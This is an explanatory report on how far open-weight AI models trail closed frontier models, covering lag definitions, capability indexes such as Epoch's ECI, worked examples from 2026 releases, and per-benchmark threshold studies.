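# How far open-weight AI models trail the closed frontier, and how fast they would catch up if it stopped moving

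## What open-weight models are and how their lag is defined

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and others can use the model only through the developer's service or approved partners. In recent years the most capable models have consistently been closed. The lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail them. Since 2023 it has ranged from a few months to about a year, depending on who measures it and how.

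A company deciding whether to run a model on its own hardware can use the lag to estimate what it would give up. Governments are concerned about security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the lag as the time defenders with access to the strongest closed systems have to fix weaknesses before similar abilities may become available to everyone without the same safeguards.

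The lag also bears on proposals to pause AI development. In what this report calls a leaders-only pause, the leading closed developers would stop making more capable models while everyone else carried on. Open-weight models would keep improving and might eventually reach the frozen frontier, the level at which the leaders had stopped. The time needed to reach it is also a lag, but not the one people usually quote.

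### Weights, and what "open" leaves out

A model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation it performs, and a long list of numbers that fill in the plan, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs the model over huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model.

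Hardware limits which open-weight models a person can run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a popular index of model quality to compare the best models that fit on each class of machine. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. So "anyone can run it" means anyone who can rent or buy a good deal of equipment, or pay one of the many companies that host open-weight models.

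Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, also requires developers to release the code that produced the weights and information about the data. Few leading developers do this, and when Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, none included the required data information. Fully open models exist (a Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of its national model), but they are not the most capable open-weight models. Everything below covers models with downloadable weights, whether or not their code and data are public.

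Licences further complicate what counts as open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes the terms under which Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Products must display "Built with Muse", and companies that make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. Users must accept a policy on permitted uses, and the terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. It is not open by the standards of open-source software, but it counts as open for measuring the lag because people can download and run it, and Lambert expects many of them to ignore the licence.

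The distinction matters for safety because a developer cannot take back published weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, patch the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options, since other people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines.

### Who releases open-weight models

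As of December 2026, the best open-weight model on general measures is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three other Chinese developers are also at or near the top. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series and released GLM-5.3 in August. DeepSeek makes the V4 series. Alibaba makes the Qwen series, and in July it previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 and promised to release the weights later.

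American companies had fallen well behind by the autumn of 2026 and then partly caught up. Meta's Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's first model, Beam, came out in the same week of October. Without those two, by Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. Amazon (2026) followed on 1 December with Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model. Nvidia has its Nemotron models, and Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, have published the weights of smaller ones. The main European developer is the French company Mistral, with Mistral Large 4.

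The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between Chinese and American models, so a figure for one cannot be used for the other. The two comparisons overlap heavily at present because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight model is Chinese. But Ergo is an open American model, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a closed Chinese one, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists as available only through Alibaba's service. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also closed for twelve days, from 23 October to 4 November 2026, when people could use it but nobody outside Moonshot could download it. During that time it counted towards China's distance from the United States but not towards the distance between open and closed models. Readers need the national comparison to judge what export controls on chips have achieved, and the open one to judge what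 anyone will soon be able to download.

### Benchmarks and the frontier

Judging whether one model has caught up with another requires a scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, but different benchmarks can give very different results for the same two models. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Amazon measured the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work done by typing commands to a computer, Amazon measured Kimi at 35.7 and Fable at 70.2.

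Combined indexes average over such differences. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis publishes two of them. The current version of its Intelligence Index combines nine demanding tests. The tests change from version to version, so the index suits comparisons of this month's models but is awkward for comparisons across years. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* therefore also carries a Progress Index, which the company says is meant to compare models released years apart. It is built with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. This method can place two models on one scale even if they were never given the same tests, provided that enough other models link the tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), the subject of the next section, uses the same idea.

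The frontier on a scale is the best score that any model of a given kind has reached by a given date. Unless otherwise specified, it covers closed models that the public can use. The frontier never falls. It stays flat for weeks, then jumps when someone releases a better model.

### The lag and the score gap

Take a date t. Let s be the highest score that any open-weight model has reached by then, and let T(s) be the date on which a closed model first scored s or more. The lag is

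L(t) = t − T(s).

The lag is the number of days since a closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* describes it as the horizontal distance between two curves, one for open-weight models and one for closed models, each showing the best score to date plotted against time.

The vertical distance is the score gap, the number of points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day. The lag and the score gap need not move together. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had just come out with a score of 60, which widened the score gap to nine points. The lag stayed the same because the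 new model didn't change when closed models first reached 51.

Score gaps are also measured in units specific to each index. Mozilla's snapshot of 1 September 2026 has the best open-weight model three points behind on the Intelligence Index and five behind on the ECI, but readers can't compare those gaps without knowing how much a point is worth on each scale. The main reason to prefer lag is that it is measured in days, which are the same on every index. Lag still depends on what the test measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months on general capability for early 2026, six to seven months on cyberattack skills, and about seven months on working out furniture assembly from photographs.

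### A worked example from December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated the lag of each major open-weight release using the Progress Index for 3 December 2026. He counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten the release's score.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it is dated 1 September. The lag at Kimi's release was therefore 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because Kimi was still the best open-weight model and the formula adds one day for each day that passes without a better one.

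Amazon's Ergo came out on 1 December with a score of 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, so it was 175 days behind at release and 177 two days later. Its release did not change the overall lag because 323 is below Kimi's 337. Only an open-weight model that sets a new open record can reduce the lag, and even that may not be enough. If Fable 5.1 scored a few points above 337, and a new open-weight model scored between the two, the lag would still be measured from 1 September.

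The lag therefore follows a sawtooth pattern, rising by one day per day and then dropping suddenly. Raschka's figures are enough to reconstruct the last big rise and drop. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, when Raschka puts the model 95 days behind. Ninety-five days earlier was 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If no other open-weight model overtook Kimi K3 before its successor arrived, the lag changed as follows.

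| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Closed models first got there | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Kimi K3 | 23 April | 95 |
| 3 November | Kimi K3 | 23 April | 194 |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 September | 64 |
| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 September | 93 |

The condition may not hold, because GLM-5.3, which came out in August, may have scored above Kimi K3 on this index. If it did, the November peak was lower than 194, but the shape would be the same.

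The two release-day lags, 95 and 64 days, average about 80 days, while the mean over every day from 27 July to 3 December is about 129. Two people could therefore truthfully report lags of under three months and over four months from the same scores and dates. Release-day figures are taken when the lag is lowest, so they always make open models look closer to the frontier than a daily average does. In general, if a model arrives *a* days behind and holds the open record for *n* days, its average lag over that stretch is about *a* + *n*/2. Epoch AI averages day by day. Raschka and yaroslavvb, whose formula is D − T with D fixed at the release date, mostly report release-day figures. A reader should first check which method a reported lag uses, because the choice can change the number by half or more even when people agree about the models.

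The method is also coarse, because the closed frontier moves in jumps and T(s) can only land on the dates of record-setting closed releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are 14 points apart on the Progress Index, which corresponds to 84 days, from 9 June to 1 September. Since any test has some error, a difference of a point or two can change the measured lag by weeks for a model whose score is near the edge of a jump.

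### Looking back and looking forward

L(t) is a backward-looking lag. It tells how long ago the closed frontier stood where the best open-weight model stands today. The forward-looking lag starts from the other end: take the best closed score of today, c, and count the days until an open-weight model first reaches it. If U(c) is the date on which that happens, then

F(t) = U(c) − t.

For a level that both sides have already passed, the two views describe the same delay. Closed models reached 337 on 1 September and open-weight models reached it on 4 November. The 64 days between are the backward-looking lag as of November. They are also how long someone in September would have had to wait for an open-weight model at 337, although nobody could have known that at the time.

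Today's frontier is always in that position. On 3 December the best closed score was 368, from Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November. The best open-weight score was 31 points lower. The data showed only that the wait for an open-weight model to reach 368 would be at least the 24 days that had already passed.

The effect of a pause depends on this unknown. If the leading developers had stopped on 3 December, the 93-day figure would still correctly describe where open-weight models stood relative to September. But everyone affected by the pause would want to know when open-weight models would reach 368, which is the forward-looking lag. The backward-looking lag stops making sense under a pause. Once an open-weight model had matched the frozen frontier, L(t) would keep rising by one day per day, counting time since 9 November, although there was nothing left to catch up with.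 The score gap avoids this problem because it can only shrink while the frontier is frozen.

The time open-weight models took to match earlier closed models, about three months, is a fair guide to how long they will take to match the latest ones if the latest step is about as hard to repeat and open-weight developers keep up their pace when no one ahead of them is moving. Neither condition is safe to assume. AISI found a fairly short lag on cyberattack skills in mid-2026 but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models had made that April. Dborin published a plot of the backward-looking lag with a forecast titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was three months behind on that date.

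### Which frontier counts

So far, "closed models" has meant models that the public can use. Developers also have models that they share only with selected partners, and others that nobody outside the company can use. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. It is sometimes possible to work out how much earlier.

Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest case. The company opened Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group on 7 April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced it the same day as part of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. The public got a model of this class 63 days later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos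 Preview carries the April date, but the company's staff had had an early version since 24 February, 42 days earlier.

At release, Ergo was 175 days behind the public frontier. If Mythos Preview would already have scored 323, Ergo was 238 days behind models under restricted access. If the early internal version would also have scored 323, which is less certain, Ergo was 280 days behind the internal frontier. The lag grows from under six months to over nine only because the frontier used for comparison changes.

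The correction varies by model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on the same day as its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, so measuring Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag against restricted models instead of public ones may not change it.

The measured lag also depends on what the test covers. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes risky-looking requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mozilla notes that the index it uses scores Fable 5 as the public gets it, with these handovers. On ordinary office work, the public and restricted versions should perform about equally. On a test of breaking into computers, the public version could look much weaker, and an open-weight model could match it while remaining far behind the restricted version that Anthropic's partners have.

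Which frontier to use depends on the question. Customers need the public frontier. Estimates of how long defenders have had a head start need the restricted frontier, since defenders are the people with access to it. Questions about a pause need the internal frontier, because the leaders would stop with whatever they had built by then, released or not, and open-weight models would have to catch up to that. Outsiders can seldom measure the internal frontier. Epoch AI leaves out unreleased models because they lack public scores, and says that this probably makes its estimate of the gap too small.

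### Which date counts

An open-weight model's measured lag depends on which release date is used, because developers often announce a model, publish its scores and sell access to it before anyone can download it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* offered the model for use on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The company met that deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on the download site Hugging Face. The lag at release was 52 days counted from the announcement, or 64 counted from the release of the weights.

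Kimi K3 had followed the same pattern in the summer. Krywko (2026) writes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled it on 17 July and promised the weights by the 27th. (Lambert dates the release to 16 July; one-day differences like this are common in these data.) In the ten days before the weights were due, Kimi K3 was in practice a closed model, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity.

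Ten or twelve days is little next to a lag of several months, though it is almost a fifth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag. The bigger risk is that a developer announces a model and then releases the weights late or never. In mid-October, Mistral and Reflection had both published scores for models whose weights were not yet out, and Meta released the weights of a better model before either of them did. Mozilla's ranking has a separate category for models whose developers have promised the weights but not released them. For most purposes, the weights' release date is the right one to use, because from then on people can run the model without asking anyone and the developer can no longer change its mind.

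Closed models can also have more than one possible release date, and the choice can change the measured lag by months. OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and opened it to users on 16 April 2025; Epoch AI lists both dates. An open-weight model that matched o3 would be 117 days further behind if the lag were counted from the earlier date instead of the later one.

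## Measuring the lag with a combined capability score

No single benchmark can track the lag for years. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Almost every 2023 model would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for 2026 models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 old and new benchmarks into one scale so that models from different years can be compared.

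Epoch AI has used the index to measure the open-weight lag twice, finding about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. A stricter rule for what counts as catching up would have raised the later figure to six months, a bigger difference than the apparent change between the two dates.

### From test scores to a single scale

The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each AI model has one number, its capability C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, is

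expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and the slope determines how much higher. ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI separates models close to 145 well, but it separates models far from 145 poorly because they all score near zero or near full marks.

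Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, which is possible because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. By the formula, A is about ten points above the old benchmark's difficulty and ten below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. If model B scored 50% on the old benchmark and model C scored 50% on the new one, C must be 20 points more capable than B, even if neither was tested on the other's benchmark. The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists this kind of comparison among the index's advantages.

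With real data, A's scores would include some luck, so the link between the two benchmarks is more reliable when more models have been tested on both. The fit also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It uses no information about release dates, developers or training compute, so an open-weight model with the same test results as a closed one gets the same score.

Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change its result. Epoch fixes the scale's position and the size of a point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model of mid-2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A point is therefore a twentieth of the difference between the two models. Epoch notes that when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, the length of task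 (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper underlying the index, received funding from Google DeepMind, which sells closed models, and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. Epoch has full rights over the index.

### Intervals and refitting

Every ECI score comes with a 90% interval, except those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The current method is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability. It reports their mean, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch fixed the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and every other model's interval is relative to those two.

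Epoch AI used the bootstrap in its May 2026 measurement of the lag. A computer draws a random sample of benchmark scores from the full collection, allowing repeats, and refits the whole index to that sample. It does this many times. The spread of the results shows how much a model's score depends on which benchmarks it was tested on.

In the May data, the interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro from 155.8 to 167.5. Some of the uncertainty is common to both, because a sample that makes the hard benchmarks look harder raises the score of every model that does well on them. The overlap therefore doesn't mean that the two might be equally good. Epoch correctly compares the models within each sample and counts how often one beats the other.

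In October 2025, when Epoch AI still scored each "thinking" setting of a model separately, GPT-5 got 150.0 with medium effort and 148.5 with high effort. This is another sign of noise, since thinking longer is unlikely to make GPT-5 less capable. Differences of a point or two therefore probably mean little, even for well-tested models.

A model's score can also change after its release. Because model scores and benchmark difficulties are estimated together, new results for one model can alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the score of every other model that took it. Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight, but when two models' scores move in opposite directions, the gap between them changes by the sum of both shifts. Between May and September 2026, Kimi K2.6's score fell from 151.6 to 151.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro's rose from 159.4 to 161.7, so the gap grew from 7.8 points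 to 10.7 even though neither model had changed. Both scores used to calculate a gap should therefore come from the same version of the index.

### How Epoch gets from scores to months

Luke Emberson's October 2025 measurement for Epoch AI covers almost three years, starting in January 2023. Emberson plotted the best ECI score to date for open and closed models, then measured the time between the two curves at each level both had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, which the headline gave as "3 months". The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lower end of zero is plausible because in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time.

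Emberson counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. By that standard, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126. On the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, the first open-weight model to score above the original GPT-4 was Llama 3.1-405B, released two months after DeepSeek-V2.

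For the May 2026 measurement, Jack Edwards and Emberson went day by day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI describes the following steps:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. Compare it, within each bootstrap sample, with every past record-holder.
3. Find the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
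4. Count the days since then.

The daily counts average four months. "Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because the open-weight model counts as level even if it scores higher in as few as 5% of the samples.

The third step favors open-weight models in another way. Read literally, it measures the lag from the last day before a clearly better model appeared, rather than from the day the matched model came out. If an open-weight model ties with the leading model, the months that model spent in the lead do not count towards the lag. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months.

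Edwards and Emberson also report that the average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the record-holder, not just tie it. Apart from a day's difference in where the count starts, this measure is the lag L(t) defined earlier, so the ECI lag in early 2026 was about six months.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October, which may be true, but the evidence is thin. The May estimate of four months is well inside October's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The two estimates are also hard to compare, because October's averages over score levels and May's over days, and one covers almost three years while the other covers five months.

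### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in the May data. GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, 150.0, in August 2025. The first closed model with a higher score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind at release.

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The score gap was now 7.75 points and the lag 156 days.

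At its recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes 202 days to rise 7.75 points. That pace comes from a straight line Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 to the 13 reasoning models (models that write out long intermediate steps before answering) that had set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, split the data by date instead and found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after.

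The same model on the same day can therefore be anything from under three months to almost seven months behind:

| Kimi K2.6 on 23 April 2026 | Days behind |
|---|---|
| Score gap of 7.75 points, converted at 14 points a year | 202 |
| Since a closed model first scored higher | 156 |
| Epoch's rule, if Kimi ties with Gemini 3 Pro | 134 |
| Epoch's rule, if it also ties with GPT-5.2 Pro | 78 |

The last two rows depend on bootstrap comparisons for this pair of models, so they only illustrate the tie rule's possible effect. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2, less than three points above Kimi K2.6. If that gap counts as a tie, the lag runs from 4 February 2026, the day before Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models.

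The difference between 202 and 156 days has another cause. Closed models jumped from about 150 to 153.5, passing Kimi's score of 151.6 by 1.85 points. That excess equals 48 days of progress at the trend rate. The remaining 5.9 points, from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, would take 154 days at that rate and actually took 156.

### Why eight points can mean four months

The averages have the same problem as the example. At 14 points a year, a gap of eight points comes to nearly seven months, but Epoch reports four. Most of the difference comes from the tie rule, since Epoch gets six months without it. Rounding and the jumps in the closed frontier could explain the remaining month. The gap and the yearly rate also come from different fits of the index, but this hardly matters because closed models gained 9.35 points on the May scores in the 259 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 13 a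 year.

The conversion doesn't always give the longer figure. On 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3, at 157.3, and the best closed one was Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. The gap of 5.2 points converts to 134 days. But the first closed model to pass Kimi K3's score, GPT-5.4 Pro, did so on 5 March, so the lag was 180 days. No closed model had beaten Fable 5 since 9 June, so the lag kept growing after the score gap stopped.

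The four-month figure suits a buyer who wants to know how old a closed model has to be before its index score can't be reliably distinguished from that of the best open model. The six-month figure is better for estimating when closed models first had a given level of capability, and so how long defenders may have had it to themselves. For a pause, the score gap is the starting point. If the frontier stopped moving, open-weight developers would still have to gain eight points. Closed developers would have needed seven months to gain that much, but open-weight developers might be faster or slower.

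Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not add the same amount of intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This objection doesn't affect the strict lag, which depends only on which model scored higher and when. Stretching the upper half of the scale to twice its length would leave every lag the same, but it would change the score gap and the trend of 14 points a year.

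### The gap at the end of 2026

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. This was a large gain even by recent standards. Epoch AI's September trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2's score was just below the upper limit.

For the gap to stay at September's five points, the best open-weight model would have to score about 169. Kimi K3, at 157.3, would be 17 points behind, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced it. K3.1 Pro came out after the September scores, but other results suggest roughly where it would rank. On the Progress Index, which Raschka used, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI score of 162.5. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it also beat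 GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. If its ECI score is between those of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the current gap is 5 to 12 points, or four to ten months at the trend rate.

That estimate comes from other indexes, which may not rank the models in the same order, and it mixes September scores with a November one. Even so, it suggests that open-weight models are unlikely to have narrowed the gap since September and fairly likely to have fallen further behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a gap of 11 to 12 points, but these are Intelligence Index points, and their similarity to the upper end of the ECI estimate is a coincidence.

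### Missing scores, wide intervals and public tests

A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score, and new open-weight models often don't have them yet. In October 2025, the best open-weight model with an ECI score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6, more than ten points below GPT-5. Epoch AI warned at the time that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because several newer open-weight models had too few results. This proved correct, as later scores and refitting roughly halved the gap for October 2025. In the September 2026 data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had been out for a month when Emberson published, has 145.0, and GPT-5 Pro, the best closed model of that October, has 150.3. Any gap measured for the most recent month or two may be overstated for the same reason.

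Even with a full set of tests, the uncertainty in one model's score can amount to months of lag. Kimi K3's interval in September ran from 154.7 to 159.7. If its true score was at the bottom of that interval, the first closed model to reach it was GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and Kimi K3 was 228 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If its true score was at the top, the first was GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and the lag was 95 days. The central score gives a lag of 144 days. These figures treat the closed models' scores as exact, which they aren't. Raschka's figure for the same release on the Progress Index was 95 days, which is at the low end of this range, so on this evidence the two indexes are consistent.

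Errors that affect all open-weight models in the same direction are worse, because averaging over more models doesn't remove them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers optimise harder for well-known benchmarks, and says their models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. If so, an index that relies heavily on public tests would make the gap look too small. If Kimi K2.6's score was just two points too high, its real level was 149.6, which GPT-5 had passed on 7 August 2025, and the lag at release was 256 days instead of 153. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a similar statistical method but includes tasks that developers have not seen.

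Developers can also choose which results to publish, and Epoch takes some scores from their reports. To limit the bias from selective reporting, Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones.

Finally, a single score doesn't show that models are good at different things. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to estimate four abilities for each model instead of one, and cites Epoch's finding that benchmark scores reflect general capability plus something Epoch called "Claudiness". Two models with the same ECI score can differ a good deal in programming or mathematics, and an open-weight model can be closer to the frontier in one than in the other. Epoch also publishes separate indexes for a few fields, and the longer lag on cyberattack skills mentioned earlier comes from one of them.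 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model on that index.

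## Measuring the lag one benchmark at a time

Researchers can find out which skills open-weight developers match quickly and which take them longer by measuring, one benchmark at a time, how long open-weight models take to match each score closed models have reached. A May 2026 study that did this for 17 benchmarks found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The public figure is close to Epoch AI's estimates from the ECI. The private figure is almost twice as long, and it is unclear how much of the difference is real.

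### The threshold method

The procedure has four steps:

1. Mark levels on the benchmark, for example every five percentage points.
2. For each level, start a clock on the release date of the first closed model to reach it.
3. Stop the clock on the release date of the first open-weight model to reach it.
4. Record the time on the clock as one data point, dated to the open-weight model's release.

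OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released the open-weight R1 on 20 January 2025. If o1-preview was the first closed model to reach a given level on a benchmark and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach it, the lag at that level is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the time horizons of six DeepSeek and Qwen models alongside those of earlier closed models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. The times below are based on time-horizon marks set five minutes apart.

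| Time horizon | First closed model | First open-weight model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | 189 |
| 20 minutes | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| 25 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated), 22 October 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 90 |
| 30 minutes | o1, 5 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 174 |

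The same benchmark therefore gives anything from three to six months within half a year of open-weight releases, depending on where the mark is.

R1 crossed two thresholds at once, so the threshold method records two lags, which average 110 days. The lag L(t) defined earlier would use only the shorter one, because the first closed model to match R1's actual horizon of 27 minutes was the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 90 days before R1. In general, an open-weight model that crosses several thresholds at once includes some that closed models reached earlier, so the threshold method tends to give longer lags than a release-day comparison of the same models.

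The method counts a lag only once an open-weight model has caught up, so it is slow to register an advance that open-weight developers can't match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes a case from WeirdML, the private test of unusual machine-learning problems. Neither R1 nor its improved version of May 2025 reached the level of the closed reasoning models on that test. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had caught up with the advance it began. By then, other benchmarks had already contributed 4.3-month lags for o1-preview and R1, while WeirdML had contributed no measurement for this advance.

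### Seventeen benchmarks

In *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Ihle (2026) applied the method to nine public and eight private benchmarks and got about 110 data points. Most of the scores came from Epoch AI's public collection. The public benchmarks include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), several mathematics tests and Terminal-Bench. The private ones include FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, METR's time horizons and WeirdML, which Ihle runs. Ihle drew one smoothed curve through the public data points and one through the private ones. Both show the lag growing since January 2025. Limiting the open-weight models to Chinese ones made almost no difference for releases after July 2024.

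The method assumes that every important model was tested on every benchmark, which is rarely true. In METR's data, the first closed model with a horizon of five minutes was GPT-4, in March 2023, and the first open-weight one was Qwen2.5-72B, in September 2024, so the measured lag is 18 months. But METR had not tested DeepSeek-V2 or Llama 3.1-405B, which both came out earlier in 2024 and score about as high as GPT-4 on the ECI. If it had, one of them would probably have reached five minutes first, and the measured lag would be shorter.

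Ihle rejected a data point if a major untested model would probably have crossed the level first and changed the lag significantly. If the same two models set the lag at several levels of one benchmark, only one of those levels counted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements and wrote a justification for each. Ihle then reviewed them by hand and overruled some, always to accept a data point that Claude had rejected. Claude also researched the benchmarks and wrote nearly all of the code. Ihle published the justifications with the data so others can check them, but with only about 110 data points, a different judge could change the curves. Ihle describes the data as the best available "with medium effort".

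Ihle says that on private benchmarks the best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models of 8 to 10 months earlier. Because the method includes old clocks, the newest open-weight models were probably somewhat closer than that. In the discussion under the study, a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 when closed models from much less than ten months earlier had beaten it. The reply was that Kimi K2.5 had closed a ten-month gap at one level but was less than ten months behind the frontier.

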